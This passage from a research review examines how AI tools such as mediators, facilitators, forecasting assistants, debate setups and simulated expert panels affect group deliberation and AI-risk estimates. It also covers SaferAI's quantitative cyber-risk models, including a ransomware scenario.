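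They also suggest that a statement could set out where a group agrees and where it disagrees. This would suit a risk panel much better than a single shared position. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, for example, such a statement could have presented the two sides' shared expectations separately from their dispute about when AI would displace humans.

For larger groups, the same paper proposes summarizing opinions in layers. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. People could check the statement at each level, which is easier than checking one that combines a thousand opinions. But an unusual point could be dropped in any of the three rounds. If it had an 80% chance of being kept in each round, it would reach the final statement about half the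 time.

Critics have objected to the focus on agreement. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who never meet are not really deliberating, and that the machine may create an illusion of consensus. He points out that the 2024 study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's related argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus.

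For an expert panel, Sætra's worry about neutrality matters more than the isolation, since Delphi keeps panellists apart on purpose. People may examine an AI statement less carefully if they regard it as impartial, and a panel needs its members to notice when the statement is wrong.

### Reflection before the discussion

A model can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group had a text discussion about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work (Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public places.

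Everyone first read a neutral introduction to the policy. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

- In 128 groups, each member talked to Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral and ask about people's reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think.
- In 132 groups, each member answered similar questions in writing, without AI.
- In 131 groups, each member watched an unrelated video.

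Discussions after the AI conversation scored higher on the Discourse Quality Index than discussions after the video, by 0.31 standard deviations (0.23 points), and than discussions after written reflection, by 0.27 standard deviations (0.19 points). Written reflection alone brought no detectable improvement over the video. For comparison, the researchers quote one participant who scored 3.8 after written reflection and another who scored 7.4 after the AI conversation.

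The gain over the video was larger in groups whose members started on opposite sides (0.38 standard deviations) than in groups without opposing views (0.04). But only 88 groups had no opposing views, and the 95% interval for their gain, from −0.27 to 0.32 points, includes the divided groups' gain of 0.27 points. The study therefore doesn't show that reflection is useless when people already agree.

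A more serious problem is that Gemma 4 also scored the discussions. The conversations may have taught people to write in a way that Gemma rates highly, even if other readers would see no improvement. To check this, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, rescore all the messages, and its group averages had a correlation of 0.88 with Gemma's. Human raters also coded 108 messages. On the 89 that both the raters and Gemma marked as relevant to the policy, the raters' total scores had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's.

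These checks show that Gemma's scores were broadly sensible, but not that the gain would hold with a different scorer. If Gemma had wrongly added 0.23 points to every group in the AI condition, which would account for the entire gain over the video, its correlation with an otherwise identical scorer would still be about 0.99. The human sample contained 36 messages from each condition, too few to measure such a small gain. Gemini scored every message, so a simple test would be to estimate the gain again from its scores. A larger set of human ratings would be a better test, because the two Google models may have similar preferences.

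The AI conversation made people change their minds earlier. Before the discussion, 30.1% of those who had talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% after written reflection and 17.4% after the video. By the end, the average change was about the same in all three conditions.

People who reflected in writing were about twice as likely as those who reflected with Gemma to admit that they lacked knowledge of the policy (41.7% against 21.5%). Everyone who reflected in writing was asked what they didn't know, while Gemma asked this only in some conversations. Such an admission earns no points on the index, though it might be the most useful thing a person could say on a forecasting panel. An organiser who uses AI-guided reflection for a risk panel should have the model ask every panellist what they don't know.

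### Pooling facts that different people hold

Researchers cannot mark a group's answer to a question like whether to fund public broadcasting as correct, so the closest tests of accuracy come from hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, a group has to choose the best of several options. Some facts are known to everyone and others to only one or a few members. No member can reliably identify the best option alone, but the group can by combining what its members know. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

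Two large experiments tested whether an AI facilitator could help. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the facilitator joined a live text discussion, where it could summarise what people had said and invite quiet members to speak. It was not given the correct answer in either experiment.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found no improvement in decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a large one:

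| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| Decision | Which city should host a sporting event | Which candidate a university should hire |
| Initial information | Made the same wrong city look best to everyone | Made a different candidate look best to each member |
| AI facilitator | GPT-4o, with a message every 90 seconds | GPT-5, with a message when it seemed useful |
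| Definition of success | A majority chose the best city | All three chose the best candidate |
| Success without help | 31% | 32.6% |
| Success with the AI facilitator | 23% | 56.5% |
| Success with other help | 30% with a human facilitator, 21% with a written reminder to share information | Not tested |

In the first experiment, the AI facilitator got people to share more facts. AI-facilitated groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator (another participant, not a professional). All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help.

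The extra facts did not lead to better choices. Alsobay and colleagues counted the good and bad points that each group's members had mentioned, and used the count to calculate which city the group would have chosen. By that count, 63% of the AI-facilitated groups would have picked the best city, but only 23% did. Among groups without help, 60% would have and 31% did. Much of the failure therefore came after the facts had been mentioned. The groups' choices were more closely related to what people said about the wrong city, which everyone had initially favoured, than to what they said about the best one.

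The definition of the best city explains part of this. The researchers counted every good point as 1 and every bad point as −1, so a group that cared mainly about transport could reasonably have chosen a different city. In the hiring experiment, participants knew that the correct candidate was the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional", which left much less room for legitimate disagreement.

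The differences between the four conditions in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. The 8-point drop with the AI facilitator has a 95% interval from roughly a 23-point drop to a 7-point gain. On the first experiment's task, a small benefit is possible, but a gain as large as the one in the hiring experiment is very unlikely.

### Why the hiring experiment went better

In the hiring experiment, one copy of GPT-5 read the discussion and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 by how much each would help. If the highest score exceeded 70, another copy wrote the message, which could be a summary, a prompt to a quiet member, or an argument for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. In a third of the groups everyone saw the messages, in another third each member had a private facilitator, and the remaining groups had no help.

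Of the 46 groups in each condition, 26 answered correctly with a shared AI facilitator and 26 with private ones, compared with 15 without help. Across the two AI conditions, the share of correct groups was about 24 percentage points higher than without help, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 41. The private facilitators reduced repetition of facts everybody already knew. The shared facilitator led members to reveal more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 out of six compared with 1.7. Participants preferred the shared facilitator.

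Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator may have succeeded where the earlier one had not because of the design and timing of its messages. That is plausible, but the newer facilitator also used a stronger model, GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o, and the tasks differed. In their study, each of the three members had information favouring a different candidate, so one member began with a reason to support the right one, whereas nobody did in the city experiment. Helping a group take one member's case seriously is probably easier than helping it discover a case that no member has seen. Running the newer facilitator on the city task would show how much of the difference in results comes from the facilitator.

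A hiring group succeeded, and its members received a bonus, only if all three voted for the best candidate. The AI facilitators more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more frequent agreement, with little change in how often an agreed answer was right.

If half of the groups without help voted unanimously, multiplying the odds by 4.11, the figure for private facilitators, would raise that share to about 80%. Correct groups would make up 65% of the unanimous groups without help (32.6 out of 50) and 70% of those with it (56.5 out of 80), so nearly all of the gain would come from groups agreeing more often. A different starting share could give a quite different result. The proportion of individual final votes that were correct would measure accuracy better, since it doesn't depend on unanimity.

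Reaching the right decision together benefits a hiring committee, which must choose one person. It may matter much less for a forecasting panel, because the organiser can average the members' estimates even if they disagree.

The researchers also excluded 48 of the 186 groups they recruited, mostly because someone did not cast a final vote. They set the exclusion rules in advance, but the result could still be biased if the facilitator affected which groups finished. Another team should repeat the experiment before organisers rely on a gain of 24 points.

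### Delegating deliberation to AI representatives

People may not have time to take part in every discussion that affects them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes a personal AI representative as a solution. The system interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and uses the notes to write opinions and rank group statements when the user is away. The user can correct anything it has written, and a weekly email asks them to review one of its actions.

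By the time of the paper, the public platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 representatives. Opinions that the representatives wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic (0.649), on a measure where 1 means the same direction of meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Longer notes about the users did not make the opinions more distinctive.

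Only 33 opinions were based on interviews, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, the repeated phrase is hard to explain unless the model was filling gaps in its notes with its own standard answer, as Low and colleagues also suspect. An organiser who sent such representatives to an expert panel might count 54 opinions but get much less information than 54 people would provide. The experts would also lose the chance to hear something that changed their minds. Delegation might work for routine consultations that people would otherwise miss, but it is a poor choice for a risk panel, where the organiser needs what each expert knows.

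### What an expert panel could use

None of these experiments asked experts to estimate the probability of harm from AI. Most participants were members of the public who had never met, and they discussed policies or solved a puzzle for less than an hour. The puzzles were designed so that the group's combined facts identified the best answer. The members of a panel on AI catastrophe may not have enough information between them to do that, even if they share everything they know.

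Some panels also have little unshared information to pool, as in the adversarial collaboration, where participants already knew each other's arguments. A panel of power-grid engineers, security specialists and AI researchers is more like a hidden-profile task, because each may know of a danger the others have never considered. Even on such a panel, a facilitator's prompt won't help if an employee of an AI company knows something relevant but isn't allowed to reveal it.

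The most promising use of AI facilitators is prompting quiet members to contribute. The facilitators increased some form of information sharing in both experiments, and the prompts take little effort and carry little risk. Having an AI argue against an early consensus is riskier on a panel that estimates probabilities. The panel has no answer sheet for checking an argument for, say, 40%, and a fluent model might move it in the wrong direction. In the hiring task, members could check an argument for another candidate against their information sheets.

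AI-guided reflection would fit easily into the private stage of the IDEA protocol. It might improve the arguments of people who disagree, which is useful to anyone who later reads their rationales. But the organiser should collect first estimates before participants talk to the model, in case its questions steer everyone the same way.

A Habermas-style mediator could then draft a summary of where the panel agrees and disagrees, with the original rationales beside it. The panel's probability should still come from the panellists' private final estimates, not from the mediator.

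## AI assistants for individual estimates

Panellists may consult a language model before they record their private estimates, whether or not the organiser provides one. For example, a panellist might be estimating the chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks cause $100 billion of damage by 2030. An assistant could find records of past attacks and what they cost, and suggest a base rate (how often comparable events have happened). It could challenge the panellist's reasoning, perhaps by asking whether companies would improve their defences. It could also give its own forecast, which the panellist could simply copy.

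Recent tools combine most of these tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, built by FutureSearch, whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had read 16 websites, and after five it gave a 7% chance, with reasons that included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the possibility that people wouldn't bother with a daily nasal spray. Its answer also included the objection that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to show that the rate had halved. An organiser could use such an objection to fix a question before the panel sees it.

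### A trial from 2023

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested assistants in November 2023. They analysed forecasts from 991 people recruited online, who predicted six quantities for the end of that December. These included the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide, the dollar's value in roubles, and Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency). The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants:

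- The good assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, with instructions to forecast as superforecasters do.
- The poor assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- The comparison assistant was an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all.

| Error (lower is better) | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
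| Individual average, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Individual average, without the Bitcoin question | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

(The researchers divided the errors on each question by the standard deviation in the comparison group, so that they could average across questions.)

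The good assistant reduced the average individual error by 24% and the poor one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The similar results are surprising because the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question. Its forecast for the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea was almost six times the true figure, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

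The Bitcoin question explains part of the result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin and answered far too low. The median answer from the poor assistant's users was about 100,000 times higher and closer to the truth. In an unplanned analysis that left out this question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

Even the poor-quality assistant helped, which Schoenegger and colleagues suggest is because discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that the assistant gave them a rough sense of scale. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day could be wrong by a factor of ten, so even an assistant that overestimates by 46% would help. The trial doesn't isolate the cause, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. If the sense of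 scale was the main reason, experts giving probabilities in their own field should gain much less.

The trial also had no group without AI. It shows that people did better with GPT-4-Turbo than with a weak chatbot that gave no forecasts, but not how they would have done with a search engine.

The medians matter more for a panel. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are the errors of the median forecasts or the medians of the individual errors. Either way, without the Bitcoin question, the poor assistant made the middle of the group less accurate (0.28 against 0.15) while improving the individual average. It probably prevented some wild guesses but pulled people with more sensible estimates towards its own mistakes. Taking the median already protects an organiser from wild guesses, so the assistant would mainly make the panel's estimate less accurate.

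*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study by Fügener and colleagues with a similar result, in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate. Giving each panellist a different model might not help much, because Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts.

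### How AI forecasters compare with skilled people

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since that trial. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its Pros, forecasters with strong records, with a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

| Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
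|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

The gap in the summer was far too small to show which team was better, and four of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot. As recently as May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reported that the Pros were well ahead and projected that simple bots would overtake them around June 2027.

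In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, gave similar results. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

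Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer. Its stronger objection is that the AI systems could copy existing forecasts. About half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the AI systems could see the current price or forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 forecasters on the leaderboard and found that none clearly beat the price after he allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either.

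On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. There is less evidence about how well they answer the questions a risk panel asks, many of which are conditional, such as the chance of a catastrophe if governments add no safeguards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there thought in late 2026 that the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Neither AI systems nor people have a track record of forecasting catastrophes.

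### Whether the person adds anything

If the AI alone is as accurate as a skilled forecaster, improving an ordinary person's estimate is an easy test for an assistant. A harder test is whether the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared all three in a small pilot. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market, and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each team of three discussed ten questions, with or without a language model, and its members then forecast separately. Ming then grouped the people who had AI by how they used it.

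| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| With AI: mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| With AI: used it to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| With AI: reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with the AI did better than the AI alone. Ming found that they scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives. But the other 33 people who had AI were in groups that did worse than the AI alone. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

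The average for all 42 people with AI works out at about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 without it. This comparison is fairer than one using only the nine successful users. People chose how to use the AI and Ming classified them afterwards, so those nine might have been good forecasters anyway. Team members also discussed the same questions, so the results provide less evidence than the same number of people working separately would. Ming calls the findings preliminary and plans a larger study.

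*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested a simpler kind of pairing, averaging a person's predictions with a model's, in a tournament about new business ventures. It reports that no pairing, including the best human with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed that model alone. The people and models made their predictions separately, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from working together.

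A little algebra shows when a person's estimate is worth including. Let $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ be the typical sizes of the human's and the model's errors, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors. If neither forecaster is consistently too high or too low, giving the human some weight helps only when

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_h}$$

Suppose the human's errors are typically twice as large as the model's. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, giving the human 20% of the weight makes the typical error about 11% smaller than the model's alone, while a simple average makes it about 12% larger. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 or more, the human should get no weight. A panellist who relies on the same news articles as the model may add nothing, while one who has run a power grid may add a lot despite being a worse forecaster overall.

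Changing the model's instructions is one way to lower the correlation. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts that tell a model to predict whether human forecasts are too high or too low and then adjust in the opposite direction.

Schoenegger and colleagues warn that any advantage from pairing a person with an AI assistant may be temporary. They compare forecasting with chess, where people could improve on a computer's play for about ten years, until 2004, before computers became much stronger. The same change may take longer in forecasting AI risk, since chess programs get a clear result after every game.

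### Persuasion, anchoring and AI debate

A panellist may adopt an assistant's view because its evidence is good or because its arguments are persuasive. In the first study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

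The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but a panellist usually records an estimate within minutes.

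These experiments concerned policy attitudes, and the AI had instructions to persuade. A forecasting assistant wouldn't normally have those instructions, and an expert may notice errors that a member of the public would miss. Even so, an organiser should keep the assistant's answers short and have it link each claim to a source, because a panellist can check three claims but probably won't check 37.

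Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even when no argument supports it. Someone who would have said 5% may see the model's 20% and settle on 14% without learning anything about the risk. The model's 20% might come from a published survey of opinions on AI risk. A panel using the model would then repeat the opinions of the survey's respondents, and a later reader might count the panel and the survey as independent evidence.

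An organiser could instead have two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, which might help with the problem that Hackenburg and colleagues found. In a typical experiment, the judge answers a question about a text that only the debaters can read. The researcher knows the answer, and a debater can quote the passage that supports it.

When two AIs debate a forecast, neither can cite the outcome as evidence. If one argues that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% and the other argues for 20%, a judge who finds them equally convincing may settle near 10%, even if the evidence strongly favours the lower figure. The answer would then depend largely on which two positions the organiser chose. Debate seems more useful for narrower disputes, such as whether a past cyberattack is a fair comparison, where each side can point to evidence that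 the judge can check.

To separate movement towards the model from movement towards the truth, let $h$ be the panellist's first estimate, $m$ the model's forecast and $f$ the final estimate. The share of the distance to the model that the panellist moved is

$$w = \frac{f-h}{m-h}$$

A panellist who starts at 5%, sees the model's estimate of 20% and finishes at 14% has $w = 0.6$. If the true chance is 20%, the change cuts the avoidable part of the expected Brier score from 0.0225 to 0.0036. If the true chance is 2%, it raises that part from 0.0009 to 0.0144. Because $w$ is the same in both cases, it measures how much the model influenced the panellist, but not whether the estimate improved.

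An organiser can learn more about how panellists use an assistant by setting practice questions with known answers and having the assistant give deliberately wrong advice on some of them. A panellist who moves 60% of the way towards the assistant's estimate when it is right, but only 10% when it is wrong, can tell good advice from bad, at least on those questions, while one who moves 60% in both cases is just following the assistant. The organiser should warn panellists beforehand that some of the advice will be wrong, and correct it afterwards.

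### Combining the two numbers

The organiser could also leave the panellist's estimate alone and combine it with the model's by formula. For estimates of 5% and 20%, the mean is 12.5%. The alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. These are 1 to 19 and 1 to 4, so

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{19} \times \frac{1}{4}} \approx 0.115, \qquad \frac{0.115}{1 + 0.115} \approx 10.3\%$$

The mean makes sense if the organiser thinks one of the two has understood the problem but can't tell which. It then gives equal weight to a 5% chance and a 20% chance. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both are reading the same evidence with errors that are as likely to double the odds as to halve them.

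The second method also handles new evidence consistently. If both forecasters learn something that should triple the odds, the method gives the same answer whether each forecaster's odds are tripled before combining or the combined odds are tripled afterwards. With the mean, tripling first gives 28.2% and combining first gives 30%.

The choice matters much more for very low estimates. If the panellist says 0.1% and the model's forecast is 20%, the mean is about 10% and the geometric method gives about 1.6%. A single high estimate largely determines the mean, while a very low estimate has much more influence on the geometric result. This makes the geometric method risky if panellists write 0.1% when they only mean "very unlikely". Organisers should choose the method before they see the estimates, and publish both results if they differ this much.

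Neither method is right if the two forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose they both began with a base rate of 2%, and each raised it for different reasons. The organiser should multiply the base-rate odds by the strength of each forecaster's evidence, which gives about 39%, higher than either estimate. In practice a panellist and a model share much of their evidence, so 39% would usually be far too high. To judge how much they share, the organiser needs their reasons as well as their estimates.

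These formulas give each forecaster equal weight. If the model has been much more accurate on similar questions, it should get more weight. With three-quarters of the weight on the model, the mean rises to 16.3% and the geometric method gives 14.5%. Nobody knows the right weights for catastrophe estimates, so equal weights are a reasonable default.

### Recording the private estimate first

All of this works better if the panellist records an estimate before using the assistant. If the panellist moved from 5% to 14% after seeing the model's 20%, averaging the 14% with the 20% gives 17%. The model's estimate then has 80% of the weight instead of half, and the organiser wouldn't know that without the first estimate.

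A sensible order would be:

1. The panellist records an estimate and a rationale alone.
2. The assistant provides evidence, base rates and objections, but no forecast of its own.
3. The panellist records a second estimate.
4. The panellist sees the assistant's forecast and records a final estimate.

The change between the first two estimates reflects the evidence and discussion, and the last change reflects the assistant's number. People also change their minds when they think again, so a randomly chosen part of the panel should spend the same time with a search engine instead of the assistant.

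Panellists who commit to a number first may then use the assistant to look for confirmation. In Ming's pilot, the people who used AI to check a guess had the worst scores. Ming didn't assign anyone to use the AI in that way, so the habit may not have caused the poor scores. A simple precaution is to keep the panellist's number from the assistant and have it look for evidence for both high and low estimates.

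The first estimates are also a backup. If the assistant turns out to have given the whole panel a wrong figure for past cyberattack losses, the organiser will still have the estimates made without its help.

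## Simulated expert panels and the risk models they feed

A dozen people can estimate the chance of a single outcome in a few weeks. A risk model, which calculates overall harm from smaller estimates, may need thousands of them, and few experts have time to provide that many. Some researchers therefore use language models to simulate expert panels.

### How a risk model divides up a harm

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for building such models in December 2025. Murray and colleagues want it to support specific claims, such as that an AI system with a certain test score would probably push expected annual losses above $1 billion. For cyberattacks, the model multiplies four factors:

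$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

An attack has several steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumes that an attacker must succeed at all of them. If $P_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ after completing the one before, then

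$$P(\text{success}) = P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_n$$

One of SaferAI's scenarios is a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock or steal the victim's files and demand payment. The model's baseline without AI is ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. About 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000, so the average ransom per successful attack is $165,000. If an attack has five steps, each with a 55% chance of success, about 5% of attempts succeed and the criminals collect about $16.6 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at every step to 65%, the total rises to about $38 million, even though no single step has become much easier.

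To connect these factors to AI, SaferAI uses two sets of hacking tests: Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimate each factor assuming an AI system that can solve every task up to a given difficulty. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert makes 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range. Over two rounds, each expert gives 400 numbers for this scenario, and SaferAI built nine scenarios.

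Software then draws random values from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times for all the experts. The result is a range of possible totals, which also reflects the experts' disagreements.

### One estimate and two groups of experts

An earlier workshop shows how difficult it can be to estimate even one of these factors. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with an AI system's help. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They then estimated the chance for each of five Cybench tasks, assuming that task was the hardest the AI could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks.

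The experts put the chance at 30 to 35% with the AI systems of the time, and at 40 to 65% with one that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide mainly because two groups of experts worked separately and reached different conclusions. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware involves many connected ones.

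The published estimates for the fourth task, an escape from a restricted programming environment, show what the discussion did:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the groups' means | 18 points | 25 points |

Each group moved closer to agreement while the two groups moved further apart. An organiser who ran only Group B would have seen perfect agreement on 33%, and one who ran only Group A would have seen near-agreement on almost 60%. With five people, chance could easily explain the wider gap. Organisers should still run at least two groups separately if they can, because agreement within one group may reflect whichever argument gained support there first.

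More puzzle results would not settle this dispute, since the groups disagreed about what the puzzles mean for real attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that come closer to the harm itself, such as comparing how well people carry out a realistic task with and without AI. They also found that the experts interpreted the question differently. Some wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had, neither of which the organisers had specified.

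### SaferAI's human and simulated panels

For the ransomware scenario, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put the same questions to people and to a language model:

| | Human panel | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five expert roles |
| Rounds | Two, with an online discussion between them | One |
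| Chances of success | | Within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Counts and damage | | Up to 70% lower than the human estimates |
| Spread of estimates | Wider | Narrower |
| Total risk as the AI solves harder tasks | Rises steadily | Sometimes falls |
| Extreme losses as the AI solves harder tasks | Become more prominent | No clear pattern |

The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both panels started from the same estimates of each step's success without AI. Suppose the estimate for one step is 60%, and the experts raise it to 66% while the simulated panel raises it to 62%. The two answers differ by only about 6% in relative terms, but the experts' increase is three times as large. Comparing the increases would be fairer, because the risk model is meant to measure how much AI changes the probability of success.

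The differences in counts and damage matter more because the model multiplies them. Two factors that are each 70% too low make the total about 11 times too low. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. The experts could still be wrong, since they disagreed with each other most about these same quantities, and nobody knows how many criminal groups a future AI system would attract.

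A mistake is easier to identify when the estimated risk falls as the AI improves. The instructions described an AI that could do the hardest task and every easier one, so its help to criminals should not shrink as the tasks get harder. The simulated panel may have judged each task by how relevant it seemed to the attack instead of treating it as a level of ability. SaferAI's ranking of the tasks by difficulty could also be wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers whether or not they had thought about each one.

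Experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently without taking that value into account. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of difficulty.

In two of SaferAI's other scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the simulated panel's estimates implied that the AI of October 2025 made attacks less harmful than no AI at all. The model's rationales suggested that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how the software turns a range into an average. For counts and damage it uses a distribution with the mean

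$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest possible value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. Suppose the starting estimate for some quantity has a low of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a high of 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. The simulated panel raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 8 to 20. The mean drops to 12.7. The panel expects more harm in the typical case, yet the model reports nearly half as much because the panel left out the extreme cases.

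Eight of the nine scenarios depend entirely on simulated estimates of AI's effect, though a cybersecurity expert checked these for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The finding that AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios mostly reflects Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers.

### Whether to divide the question at all

An organiser could avoid most of this work by asking experts directly for the total annual damage. A reader named Fabien argued for this in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's introduction to its method. He said that experts who agree on every small estimate but disagree about the total must disagree about how to combine the estimates. If the organiser chooses the formula, the published result doesn't show that disagreement.

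He also pointed out that the parts affect each other. If attacks become twice as likely to succeed and the extra profit attracts twice as many criminals, the harm quadruples. An expert asked only about the number of criminals may not account for this. But heavy losses might also lead companies to improve their defences, which would reduce later losses.

The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total may be imagining different attacks. The team accepted that the model treats its factors as independent and relies on only two sets of tests. It would like to collect both narrow and total estimates in future and compare them.

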